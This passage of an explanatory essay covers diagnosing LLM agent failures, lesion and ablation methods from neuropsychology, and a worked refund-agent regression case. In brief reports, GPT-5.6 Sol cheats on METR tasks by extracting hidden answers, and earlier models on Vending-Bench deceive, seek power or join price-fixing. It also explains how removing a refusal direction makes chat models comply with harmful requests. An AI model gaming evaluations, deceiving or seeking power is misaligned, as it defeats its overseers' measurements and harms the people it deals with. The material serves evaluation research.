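Even perfect agreement between annotators would establish what happened but not why. Both may label two runs of the refund agent "paid without approval", although the agent misread the amount in one and neglected a rule in the other. Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), make the stronger claim that better models won't be enough to remove all the failures on their list. Labels alone can't establish this, so researchers would need to put a better model into the same system and count the failures again.

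Step records are most useful for showing the order of events. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports that the main problem is more often a failure to correct a mistake than the mistake itself. Agents kept their original answer even after receiving corrections or new evidence. This resembles perseveration, and an engineer can test for it by inserting a clear correction into a saved run and checking whether the agent changes its answer.

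### A simulated year in business

Some failures may appear only over very long runs. *Vending-Bench* (2025) gives an agent a simulated vending machine business to run. Each job, such as ordering stock or setting a price, is simple, but the agent's performance often deteriorates over time. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a second version, in which the business runs for a simulated year and some suppliers try to cheat the agent. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

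Agents have improved at this. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 in February 2026, according to Futurism, and Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in July, according to TechFeed. TechFeed also reports that each run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs, which created the benchmark, estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

The gap between $11,182 and $63,000 doesn't show how much of it comes from poor control. An agent could lose money because it forgets to restock, or because it is bad at negotiating and stocks the wrong products all year. Profits also compound, so one bad order in January can reduce the balance in December even if the agent makes no further mistakes. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark with several vending sites, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, so it also tracks separate parts of the work over time.

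A lower balance can even accompany better behaviour. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 made less money than its predecessor. Earlier models had deceived others and sought power to win. Andon Labs found no such behaviour in Opus 4.8, although it still took part in some price-fixing. The new model may have earned less because it gave up profitable tricks, because it was worse at business, or both. An engineer who looked only at the balance might have diagnosed a loss of capability.

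Goal drift is a gradual departure from the original goal over a long run. A related problem occurs in programming when an agent breaks earlier features while adding new ones. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 programming tasks whose requirements grew over eight turns. In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, the code lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later turns rarely restored it.

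The models may have lost sight of the earlier requirements, or the program may have become too complicated for them. Giving a model all eight requirements in one message would help separate these explanations. If it then writes a correct program, it can handle the requirements together, and the trouble lies in keeping to them as the conversation develops. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found that failures grow disproportionately with the length of the task. We would expect the same pattern from small, independent errors at every step, so it doesn't establish drift without a comparison to the failure rate predicted from the separate steps.

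### How scoring changes the verdict

All these measures depend on what counts as a success. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with its usual harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated.

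| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these estimates a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Counting a cheating run as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it didn't show. Excluding cheating runs avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Such tasks were already scarce, as only 5 of the 228 were meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

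As with GPT-6.1 Astra, the model may have neglected the restriction, misunderstood it or given it less weight than its score. METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat, so an evaluator could state the restriction clearly just before the relevant step and see whether the cheating stops.

Refusals cause a similar problem. Vals AI tested Claude Fable 5 on difficult science questions and, when it refused one, gave that question to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a combined score of 93%, which fell to 56% when refusals counted as failures. Neither score measures Fable 5's knowledge of science well, because the lower one is reduced by refusals and the higher one includes answers from Opus 4.8.

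Measuring partial work can also change how a low pass rate is interpreted. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* lists a 40% pass rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a benchmark of 30 Android programming tasks, but on average its runs came 81% of the way to a complete solution. The model evidently had many of the abilities the tasks required. It may have stopped too early, or the last part of each task may have been the hardest.

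For the refund agent, the engineer should record separately whether the agent paid the right amount to the right customer and whether it obtained any required approval. A correct $350 refund made without the required approval passes the first check but fails the second. If the agent makes correct refunds as often as before but obtains required approval less often, a single combined score would show only that it had got worse. The engineer can also record when the agent declined to act or asked for help, so that increased caution isn't mistaken for reduced ability.

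## Where the comparison with brain damage breaks down

If the refund agent still pays the right amounts but obtains approval less often, an engineer may conclude that the part of the agent responsible for control has broken. The scores alone don't support that conclusion about how the agent works inside. Neuropsychologists draw similar conclusions about patients by relying on assumptions about the healthy mind and how damage affects it. Those assumptions are debatable for people, and some fail for language models.

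### From deficits to the organisation of the mind

Cognitive neuropsychologists study how damaged minds fail in order to learn how healthy ones work. A natural explanation of a double dissociation is that the healthy mind has a component for each task and that each patient has lost one of them. Caramazza (1986), in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, made the case for studying single patients to reach such conclusions. The inference needs four assumptions:

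- Fractionation: brain damage can impair one component and leave others working.
- Modularity: the mind consists of separable components.
- Transparency: a patient's mind is the normal system minus a part, because the damage has not created new components or rearranged the old ones.
- Universality: everyone's mind had the same basic organisation before the damage.

The assumption of universality, that the systems being compared share the same basic design, is safer for two versions of one agent than for agents from different companies. If one company's model fails task A and another's fails task B, the cause may be a difference in their designs.

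Transparency is a bigger problem. Switching off some of a model's units while it runs is fairly close to brain damage, but most updates are different. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on selected examples, and this usually changes weights throughout the network. Suppose the retailer fine-tunes the refund agent to be more accommodating, and it then starts paying large refunds as soon as customers ask. The training may have left the approval rule intact and added a stronger tendency to agree. In that case, a search for a missing part would fail because nothing is missing.

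A model may also never have learned the ability it seems to have lost, in which case there was no intact system to damage. Psychologists who study developmental disorders have the same difficulty, because a child who has always had trouble reading may have organised the whole skill differently.

### Opposite deficits from one network

Reading aloud shows how wrong it can be to infer the mind's components from patients' deficits. One patient, PW, could read 67% of concrete words, such as "table", but only 13% of abstract words, such as "justice". Another, CAV, could read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. The usual inference would be that the mind has separate components for concrete and abstract words.

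Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, found the same pattern in an artificial neural network that had no such components. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, had developed the network, which learned to read 40 words, half of them concrete and half abstract. It worked in three stages:

1. A forward pathway carried information from the letters of a word to units that stood for features of its meaning.
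2. A loop of connections between these units and a set of "clean-up" units adjusted the pattern until it matched a meaning the network had learned.
3. Further connections turned the meaning into sounds.

Concrete words averaged about 18 features of meaning, compared with about 5 for abstract words. The loop could correct a rough pattern more easily when many features supported one another. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words therefore benefited more from the loop and depended less on the forward pathway.

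When Plaut removed connections from the forward pathway, only a rough pattern reached the meaning units. The loop could often repair the pattern for a concrete word but not for an abstract one, so the network made more errors on abstract words than on concrete ones. When he damaged the loop instead, the network made more errors on concrete words. The two lesions produced opposite deficits even though both pathways processed every word.

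Plaut also compared many lesions of the same size in the same place, each removing a different random set of connections. Some mainly impaired the reading of concrete words, and others mainly impaired the reading of abstract words. This makes single-case studies hard to interpret. Plaut and Shallice noted that CAV was the only patient of this kind known to read abstract words better, so half of the human double dissociation depended on one person. CAV may have lost a separate component or had an unusual injury to a shared one.

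Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and a single mechanism. They argue that these were just the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose an engineer makes 1,000 copies of an agent and damages each one at random. On average, the damage hurts recall and rule-following equally, but the difference between the two losses follows a bell curve across copies, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. About 23 copies will lose at least 20 points more on rule-following than on recall, and about 23 will show the reverse.

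If the engineer picks one copy from each tail, the double dissociation will persist however often the copies are retested, because each copy really has the deficit. But the engineer can infer little from it about how the agent is organised. Damaging the same place in many copies and checking whether the average effect differs between the two tests would teach the engineer more.

### Regular cases and exceptions

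In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria disputes how often networks without separate parts can produce double dissociations. Some early demonstrations used very small networks, in which a single unit could act as a separate component. Bullinaria argues that damage to larger networks usually produces only a single dissociation, in which the network keeps regular items but loses irregular ones.

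Networks need more damage to lose regular words because these words strengthen one another during training. Bullinaria took a partly trained reading network and gave it extra practice on individual words. Practice on "dint" improved its reading of "tint", because the two endings sound the same. Practice on "pint" made its reading of "tint" worse, and practice on "comb" hardly affected it.

Frequency can reverse this advantage. A very common irregular word may withstand more damage than a rare regular one, and Bullinaria describes how uniform damage can then produce a strong double dissociation between the two. Bullinaria considers the disagreement over Plaut's result to be mostly about terminology. Plaut's two pathways were distinct parts with different roles, but neither was dedicated to one kind of word.

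The approval rule resembles "pint" because it applies to a rare exception, large refunds. Most refunds end in immediate payment, and each one the model saw in training would have reinforced that routine. A uniform loss of quality, for instance from running the model with less precise arithmetic, might therefore affect the approval rule first, and an engineer could mistake this for a specific failure of inhibition. To check, the engineer could add an equally rare rule that requires no restraint, such as recording a code for refunds from one region. If the agent forgets the code as often as it skips approval, rarity is the more likely explanation.

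### Undamaged parts that stop working normally

Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, questions what she calls the "locality" assumption, that undamaged components continue to work as they did before the damage. One of her examples is patients who know much less about living things than about manufactured objects. Knowledge of animals relies heavily on what they look like, so damage to visual knowledge could explain part of the deficit. But such patients may also fail to recall nonvisual facts about animals. If the two kinds of knowledge normally support each other, the nonvisual facts may be intact but hard to retrieve once the visual knowledge is gone.

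Farah also reconsiders patients who have trouble moving their attention away from a location and patients who cannot consciously recognise faces. She argues that dropping the locality assumption gives a more plausible account of the healthy system in all three cases.

Locality is a poor assumption for agents too, because everything an agent reads shares one context window. If an update makes the refund agent's order-lookup tool return twenty pages instead of one, the extra text may cause the agent to neglect the approval rule, even though the rule, the payment tool and the model are unchanged.

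The remaining parts of a model can also make up for damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) switched off one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer compensated. A part may therefore have been producing a behaviour even if switching it off doesn't change that behaviour.

Backup strategies can create a dissociation in the same way. If the order database fails, the refund agent can still check a purchase by asking the customer for a receipt, but it cannot locate a parcel. It will seem to have lost only its ability to track deliveries, even though both tasks depended on the database.

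### Lesions in a chip that engineers understand

One way to judge a method is to try it on a system whose workings are already known. Jonas and Kording (2017) did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using a simulation of the 3,510-transistor chip that ran several early home computers. They counted starting each of three video games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*, as a "behaviour" of the chip. They then disabled each transistor in turn and recorded which games still started.

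Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 affected some games but not others. The chip has no parts devoted to a particular game, although a neuropsychologist might conclude from these results that some of the 385 were *Donkey Kong* transistors. Its transistors carry out small general operations, such as adding binary digits, which the games use differently.

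The comparison with a chip is limited because a chip tolerates far less damage than a brain or a language model, and because whether a game starts is a crude measure of behaviour. Recording which instructions each lesion disrupted would have led to a more accurate conclusion.

Dissociations can rule out theories even when they don't reveal components. If concrete and abstract words had depended on Plaut's two pathways in the same proportions, damage to the two pathways should not have had opposite average effects. Plaut concludes that researchers need to interpret patients' deficits with an explicit theory of how the system computes, both normally and after damage. Similarly, once a crossed pattern in the refund agent's scores has ruled out a uniform loss of ability, the engineer has to work out what each remaining explanation predicts for the next experiment.

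### Lesions inside language models

Researchers can run such experiments on language models by ablation, which means removing or switching off part of the network. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. In 18 models, they looked for units that responded more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words. Switching off those units severely impaired the models on language tests, while switching off randomly chosen units did not.

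The comparison with random units shows that the location of the damage matters as well as its amount. It is weaker evidence that language is separate from reasoning, because a language model receives every task as text. A model that can no longer process sentences will also have trouble with a logic puzzle.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for counterparts of the brain's multiple-demand network, which Duncan links to fluid intelligence, and of the regions involved in understanding other people's thoughts. They found specialised units in some models, but the models differed substantially. This is a problem for universality, because finding a lesion that impairs reasoning in one model may not help an engineer know where to look in another.

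A small lesion with large effects may reveal very little about what the damaged part does. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues report that removing a single weight can destroy a model's ability to produce sensible text and reduce its test accuracy to the level of guessing. Such a weight is essential in the same sense as the 1,560 transistors that every game needed.

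Other lesions are more selective. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, studied attention heads, which move information between places in a text. Fewer than 5% of the heads specialised in finding relevant details and copying them forward. When the researchers disabled those heads, the models missed facts in long texts and invented answers. Disabling other heads at random didn't have this effect. Performance fell less on questions that the models could answer from learned knowledge.

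A refund agent with this kind of damage might pay $350 without approval because it could no longer find the rule in the conversation. It should also have trouble quoting the rule when asked, whereas an agent with goal neglect would not. The experiment therefore isolates something that control depends on, rather than control itself.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) came closer to isolating a control function. A direction is a pattern of activity across many units. Removing one such pattern made 13 chat models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse, with little effect on most other abilities. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Refusing resembles inhibition because the model withholds the helpful reply it usually gives.

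But developers train models specifically to refuse, so this direction may control only that behaviour. Researchers could test this by removing the direction and giving the model a Stroop test or a refund that needs approval. If the model still ignored the words in the Stroop test and still asked the supervisor about the refund, refusal would be separate from those other forms of inhibition.

Developers can also build separate parts into a model. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025), AlKhamissi and colleagues divided a model's layers into four modules and trained them to specialise in areas such as language, logic and social reasoning. Switching off a module mainly harmed performance in its own area. The experiment shows that training can produce separable parts, but it does not show that ordinary models have them.

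None of these lesions isolates the ability to hold a goal or to abandon a failed routine. A lesion that did would have to lower performance on several different tests of that ability but not on the matched control versions, such as the refund conversation in which the rule appears just before the payment.

### A dementia test for chatbots

Brain-damage comparisons can also mislead when a researcher gives a model a clinical test and reads the score as a clinician would. In *Age against the machine*, a paper in the 2024 Christmas issue of the *BMJ*, which is known for light-hearted research, Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz gave several chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment. Doctors use this 30-point test to screen for early dementia, and a score of 26 or more counts as normal.

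GPT-4o scored 26, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 25, and Gemini 1.0 scored 16. All the chatbots did poorly on the visual and executive tasks, which include copying a cube, drawing a clock and joining numbers and letters in alternating order. Dayan and colleagues reported that nearly all showed signs of mild cognitive impairment and that "older" chatbots, like older patients, tended to do worse.

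Critics objected that the test's results have no established meaning for software. Doctors use the cut-off because it helps separate healthy older people from those with early dementia. A person who scores 25 may have declined, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no earlier level to decline from. The scoring also adds a point for people with no more than 12 years of education, an adjustment that has no sensible equivalent for a model.

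The comparison with ageing also fails because GPT-4 is an earlier product than GPT-4o, not the same system at a greater age. The difference between their scores reflects what OpenAI improved. Looking for decline would have required testing one model repeatedly, and there is no reason to expect a model to get worse with time if its weights and harness stay fixed.

### What an adapted test still measures

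The chatbots lost many of their points on tasks that involve pictures or drawing. A poor drawing of a clock may show that a patient can no longer plan, but a chatbot may produce one because it has had little practice at turning text into shapes. Haznitrama and colleagues found that newer models still had this kind of difficulty, generally doing better with text than with pictures across pattern puzzles, spatial search and card sorting.

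People didn't share this preference. They showed no significant difference between the text and picture versions of the spatial search, and they found the text puzzles much harder than the picture puzzles, on which people in an earlier study scored 81%. Models would therefore look impaired if compared with human scores on the picture puzzles, but many would look gifted if compared with human scores on the text puzzles.

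Some newer models could do the picture tasks, but not reliably. Gemini 3 Pro scored perfectly on the easy picture version of the spatial search but averaged 0.79 on the hard one, with a standard deviation of 0.24 over three runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy version, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so a doctor who tested it only once might have recorded almost any score.

Memory tests change in a different way. In the spatial search, a model reads through a long record of its earlier moves instead of remembering them. Haznitrama and colleagues didn't give the models a summary of the current state, because they wanted to test whether the models could work it out. The test still measures something useful, but a model's score isn't comparable with that of a person who had to rely on memory.

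The same problem affects the dementia test, in which people have to recall five words after a delay. If the words are still in a chatbot's context, it only has to find them. The Gemini models failed this task in the *BMJ* study, but clinical forgetting would be a strange explanation if they could still read the words. Before attributing the failure to forgetting, the researchers would need to know what text reached the models.

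Published tests may also appear in a model's training data. A person who has never taken a card-sorting test has to work out that the rule will change, but a model may have read dozens of descriptions of the rule change. New test items help with this. Haznitrama and colleagues generated their text puzzles with a program but took the picture puzzles from a public collection. If prior exposure had mainly determined the scores, the models should have done better on the pictures. Even with new items, though, a model may still recognise the kind of test from its procedure.

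Small changes in procedure can affect scores as much as the test items do. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 56% of the text puzzles when it chose from eight options and 38.5% when it had to write the answer. Grok 4 Fast fell from 69% to 55.5%. GPT-5 rose from 54% to 60.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Haznitrama and colleagues also switched off written reasoning for Claude and Grok on these puzzles, because long reasoning used up their output limits and made their results worse. Psychologists standardise such details so they can compare people. The best settings differ between models, so an evaluator has to choose between giving every model the same conditions and giving each one the conditions that suit it.

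### Models as brains without a prefrontal cortex

*Beyond Scaling* (Tian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares today's language models to patients with prefrontal damage, who know a great deal but cannot carry out a plan. It argues that a decade of building larger models has produced the equivalent of the brain's posterior cortex, which it associates with knowledge, pattern recognition and fluent language. The paper proposes adding an artificial prefrontal cortex to the software around the model to break down goals, manage memory and choose tools. Another component, named after the anterior cingulate cortex, would detect conflicts and correct mistakes.

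Tian and colleagues call this change of priorities the "Prefrontal Turn". They limit the analogy to function and don't claim that any part of a model corresponds to a brain region. The analogy only has to support the separation between knowledge and executive control.

Even that separation is less clean in patients than Tian and colleagues suggest. They write that people with focal prefrontal damage "categorically fail" at multi-step planning. The patients Shallice and Burgess described did have severe trouble with everyday errands, but other frontal patients do not, and some frontal patients have also lost fluid intelligence. Tian and colleagues cite Duncan's 1996 study of goal neglect to support the separation, but that study also found goal neglect in healthy people with low fluid intelligence.

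The analogy was meant to explain poor planning, so it also needs to predict something else. If models lacked a prefrontal cortex, they should do especially badly on card sorting, the best-known test of frontal damage. But Haznitrama and colleagues found that models did better on card sorting than on the other two tests they used, with more models reaching the human range. Smaller models in other studies did badly on card sorting, but they often failed to find a rule at all.

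A defender could reply that card sorting is a poor test of frontal function, since fluid intelligence explained the card-sorting deficits of Roca's patients. The prediction would then apply to multitasking tests such as the Hotel Task. That is reasonable, but defenders would have to commit to it before seeing how models perform.

Another prediction is that training larger models won't produce control. Tian and colleagues say that agency cannot emerge from more pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, and that engineers must build it into the framework. Some results are hard to reconcile with this view. In CogBattery, models with at least 27 billion parameters showed little interference on the Stroop test. In Sinha's experiments, larger models carried out longer sequences, and reasoning models did far better still. Training for reasoning comes after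 pre-training, so Tian and colleagues could accept the reasoning models' results without giving up their claim about pre-training. But this later training changes the model itself, and the models needed no separate executive layer.

They do cite evidence that knowledge isn't always the bottleneck. WideSeek-R1-4B performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1 on structured information-seeking tasks with roughly 170 times fewer parameters. It uses a lead agent to divide the work among other agents and combine their results. This organisation may help explain its success, but the two systems were also trained differently. A fairer test would compare the same model with and without the lead agent, using the same amount of computation.

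Better results from an executive layer wouldn't confirm a diagnosis of control failure either, because a repair such as an automatic approval check can work whatever caused the failure. Tian and colleagues argue that the executive layer has to run on the user's own device, partly because a remote model may act on outdated information. If a customer cancels a refund while the agent is waiting for the remote model's reply, and the agent pays anyway, the cause is its false belief that the refund is still wanted. A faster connection might prevent the mistake without improving control.

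### A rival analogy with memory

Park (2026), in *Position*, attributes many of the same weaknesses to a different part of the brain. People have explicit memory, which depends on the hippocampus and can store an event after a single experience. They also have implicit memory, which builds habits and skills through repetition. Park compares language models to implicit memory because they learn gradually, adjust their weights in response to errors and spread what they learn across many units. On this view, models plan badly because they lack explicit memory.

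Poor planning is therefore not evidence for the prefrontal account over the hippocampal one. An experiment could separate the two by giving the agent an accurate record of relevant events. A memory problem is more likely if the agent then plans well, while control is the better candidate if it still doesn't use the facts it has been given. JEV fits a control problem more closely, because it had the relevant facts but often chose the wrong action from a full record.

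Park could object that a long prompt is not an explicit memory. The hippocampus keeps similar events apart and can recover a whole episode from a small cue, while a model has to search through text. If so, JEV's trouble with a long record would be partly a memory problem. The prefrontal proposal also includes memory management, so researchers could not tell which account was right by testing an agent with both improvements. They would have to add the memory system and the executive layer separately and test each on tasks chosen in advance.

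Deciding which brain region a language model resembles adds little to this experiment. The useful predictions are about what happens when an agent gets a better record or a better-timed reminder, and an engineer can test them without making that comparison.

### Where agents make better subjects than patients

The behavioural part of neuropsychology applies to agents much better than the anatomical part, and researchers can apply it more strictly to agents than to patients. If the retailer has kept the old model and harness, it can compare the refund agent with its earlier version without assuming universality, because both sets of scores come from known versions of one system.

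Agents can also take the same test repeatedly without learning from it. Once a patient has discovered that the rule in a card-sorting test changes, the test is never quite new again. An engineer can restore the refund agent to its original state before every run, as long as the harness clears any notes or memories the agent has saved. The agent also doesn't get tired, and it doesn't recover between sessions.

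Researchers can also choose what to damage in an agent. A stroke affects whatever tissue the blood vessel supplied, and often injures several functions at once. An engineer can remove one tool or hide one message, run the test, and then undo the change. If performance falls after the change and recovers after it is undone, and this happens in many copies of the agent, the evidence linking the change to the behaviour is much stronger than in a patient whose injury nobody can reverse. But as the transistor experiment shows, that doesn't mean the function resides in the tool or message.

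These advantages depend on still having access to the same system. Companies that offer models over the internet may retire an old version, or change the serving software while keeping the model's name. A retailer that saved only the old scores is little better off than a clinician who has only a patient's school reports. If it also saved the prompts, tool outputs and settings, it can at least test a new model on the same cases, and if the old model is still available, it can repeat the original tests under the original conditions.

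## Diagnosing a deployed agent that has got worse

Suppose the retailer moved the refund agent to a newer model and installed a new harness in the same week, and the share of cases that the agent handled correctly fell from 90% to 60%. The engineer still has both models, both harnesses and the records of 300 earlier cases. (All the refund agent's figures are invented.) The engineer starts with the checks that take the least work.

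| Step | What the engineer does | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares enough cases from before and after, separately for each kind of refund | Chance, and a change in what customers ask for |
| 2 | Replays the same saved cases through the old agent and the new one | A change in customers, databases or outside services |
| 3 | Swaps the model and the harness separately | Whichever of them makes no difference |
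| 4 | Tests each step of the task alone | Weaker steps as the main cause, if the scores hold up |
| 5 | Varies length, distraction and the rules | A uniform loss, if only some conditions cause errors |
| 6 | Restates the goal partway through | An inability to apply the rule at that point, if performance recovers |
| 7 | Tries the repair on new cases | A repair that works only on the cases that suggested it |

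### Checking that the agent has changed

Over several hundred cases, chance can't explain a fall from 90% to 60%, but a change in customers' requests might. To check, the engineer can weight the new success rates by the old mix of cases:

adjusted rate = Σ (old share of each kind of case × new success rate on that kind)

Large refunds made up 40% of cases both before and after the change, so the adjusted rate is still 60%. Success on small refunds fell only slightly, from 90% to 88%, while success on large ones fell from 90% to 18%. The engineer should also rescore the old records under the current rules, in case the retailer's definition of a correct refund has become stricter.

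For the replay, the engineer restores the order database to its state at the time of each case. If the agent asks a different question this time, the customer's saved messages may not fit, so another model may have to play the customer. The old agent again handles 90% of the 300 cases correctly and the new one handles 60%. Both faced the same customers and the same data, so the cause is in the agent. If the new agent had scored 90%, the engineer would have checked the live database and the payment service next.

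### Swapping the model and the harness

The engineer then runs all four combinations on the same cases.

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 62% |
| New model | 89% | 60% |

Changing the harness lowers the score by 28 points with the old model and 29 with the new one. Changing the model lowers it by only 1 or 2 points. If the 300 cases are independent, the 95% interval for the harness's effect on the old model is a loss of about 21 to 35 points. The interval for the model's effect under the old harness runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 4. The new model may be slightly worse, but not by enough to explain a 30-point fall.

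Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, call this two-by-two grid the minimal valid design for separating the effects of model and harness. They would hold the task order, execution environment, scoring script, model settings and stopping rules constant. *MedicalHarness* (2026) instead counts stopping rules, retries and prompts as part of the harness, and lets them change with it. The refund engineer should first swap the whole harness, because the retailer replaced all of it, and then restore its old settings one at a time.

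The engineer needs to test all four combinations because a fault may appear only when a particular model runs in a particular harness. Suppose the scores had been 90% with neither change, 89% and 88% with one change each, and 60% with both. Each change alone would lower the score by at most 2 points, but together they would lower it by 30. This could happen if the new model wrote longer messages and the new harness cut conversations off at a fixed length. The engineer can measure the interaction by adding the scores for neither change and both changes, then subtracting the two single-change scores. Here that gives 90 + 60 − 89 − 88 = −27 points, compared with −1 in the actual grid.

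The same change of harness can affect two models very differently. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, tested four models with each of four harnesses. On 45 programming tasks, MiniMax M3's score rose from 31% to 63% when they replaced the Codex CLI harness with OpenCode, while DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview's fell from 36% to 32%. With so few tasks, DeepSeek's lead under Codex CLI could be chance, but the difference between a gain of 32 points and a loss of 4 is much less likely to be. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) also concludes that a harness's value depends on the model and the task, so a harness that suited the retailer's old model might not suit the new one.

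*Stop Comparing LLM Agents* argues more broadly that the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. Across all combinations of three models and three harnesses on 100 programming tasks, changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5. But a leaderboard had ranked the models close together, while the harnesses ranged from a bare loop to one with self-checks and the ability to undo mistakes. The comparison shows that a harness can have the larger effect, but not how often the harness will be the cause of an unexplained decline.

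Swaps can also show where an apparent failure of control arises. In *When Agents Fail*, the model Kimi K2.7 worked through simulated office tasks lasting several days. In 40.5% of its runs under the harness Pi CLI, it at some point announced an action in its reasoning and then produced neither an action nor a message. This never happened under OpenCode or DeepAgents. Its average score was 12 out of 100 under Pi CLI and 70 under OpenCode. Runs with a missing action scored less than 1.3 points below runs without one, so something else must have caused most of the difference between the two harnesses.

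### What the new harness does to the refund agent

A harness can lower ability as well as disrupt control, for instance by limiting how much the model reasons. The engineer therefore tests each of the five steps of a refund separately in both harnesses. The agent gets each step right 98% of the time in all four combinations, which predicts success in about 90% of whole cases. By the same reasoning behind the goal-directedness measure, the agent has the ability to score much higher than 60%.

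The next step is to compare short and long cases. Of the 120 large refunds in the replay, 24 ended before turn 18, and the new agent handled 21 of those correctly. It handled only 1 of the other 96 correctly. Under the old harness, the agent did equally well on short and long cases. The sudden drop at turn 18 suggests that the software does something at that point, whereas a gradual decline would have suggested that the model was losing track of the rule.

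Distraction does not have this effect. When the engineer fills a 12-turn conversation with complaints about a dishwasher, the agent still gets approval. It also follows the new limit when a supervisor lowers it to $150 at turn 25, so it can still adopt a new rule late in a conversation.

The engineer then reads the text that reached the model just before each payment. It includes the approval rule in the short cases but not in the long ones, because at turn 18 the new harness replaces the early messages with a summary that omits the rule. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* proposes a direct measure, "context retention", which is the fraction of task-relevant files, tests and constraints present in the model's context at each step. For the approval rule alone, retention falls from 1 to 0 at turn 18.

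This also explains why the agent could recite the rule when the engineer first asked. The engineer had asked in a fresh conversation, with the instructions still at the top. At turn 30 the rule was no longer in the model's context, so the model would have had to guess what it was. The model was therefore not neglecting a rule that it could state.

Restating the rule at turn 20 raises the overall score from 61% to 87%, while a reminder of the same length about greeting customers politely leaves it unchanged. Together with the saved text, this result supports the conclusion that the new harness drops the rule when it shortens the context, so control fails in the system without any loss of ability in the model. The result alone would not be enough to support this conclusion, because restating the rule could also help a model that had the rule in its context but did not follow it.

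The repair is to keep the retailer's instructions word for word, outside the part that the harness summarises. With the new model and the repaired harness, the agent handles 178 of 200 new cases (89%) correctly. If the diagnosis is right, the agent should also start following other early instructions again, such as recording a reason for each refund, and it does. A block on unapproved payments would have stopped the costly errors, but the agent would still not have recorded the reasons.

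### Other results behind the same fall

The live score could have fallen from 90% to 60% for different reasons. The table compares the results for the dropped rule with two other sets of results.

| | Dropped rule | General loss | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old harness | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| New model, old harness | 89% | 63% | 75% |
| Old model, new harness | 62% | 89% | 75% |
| Both new | 60% | 60% | 60% |
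| Each step alone, both new | 98% | 90% | 93% |
| Both new, rule restated | 87% | 61% | 73% |
| Both new, irrelevant reminder | 61% | 60% | 68% |
| Cases per combination | 300 | 300 | 40 |

In the "General loss" column, the drop in performance comes with the new model. This alone doesn't show a general loss, because the new model could be as capable as the old one but worse at following a rule. The deciding evidence is that the agent's 90% accuracy on each step predicts that it will complete about 59% of cases, which is almost exactly its actual rate. Restating the rule doesn't help, and errors are as common in short conversations as in long ones, and on small refunds as on large ones. The engineer should then test the new model on tasks that have little in common with refunds. If it is also worse at summarising complaints and working out delivery dates, the retailer needs a better model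 rather than more reminders.

In the last column, the agent has clearly got worse, but the cause is unclear. Each change alone seems to lower the success rate by 15 points, but with 40 cases per combination, the interval for each effect runs from a 31-point loss to a 1-point gain. The single-step score comes from 37 successes in 40 trials, so the true accuracy could be from about 80% to 97%. That range predicts a success rate between 33% and 88% over five steps, so lower accuracy on single steps might explain the whole fall or very little of it.

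Restating the rule seems to help, but so does an irrelevant reminder. The engineer would need about 1,300 cases per condition to distinguish 73% from 68% reliably. That time would be better spent reading the text that reaches the model and running a few hundred more single-step tests, which need few resources. Meanwhile, the retailer can go back to the old model and harness without knowing which was at fault.

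### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

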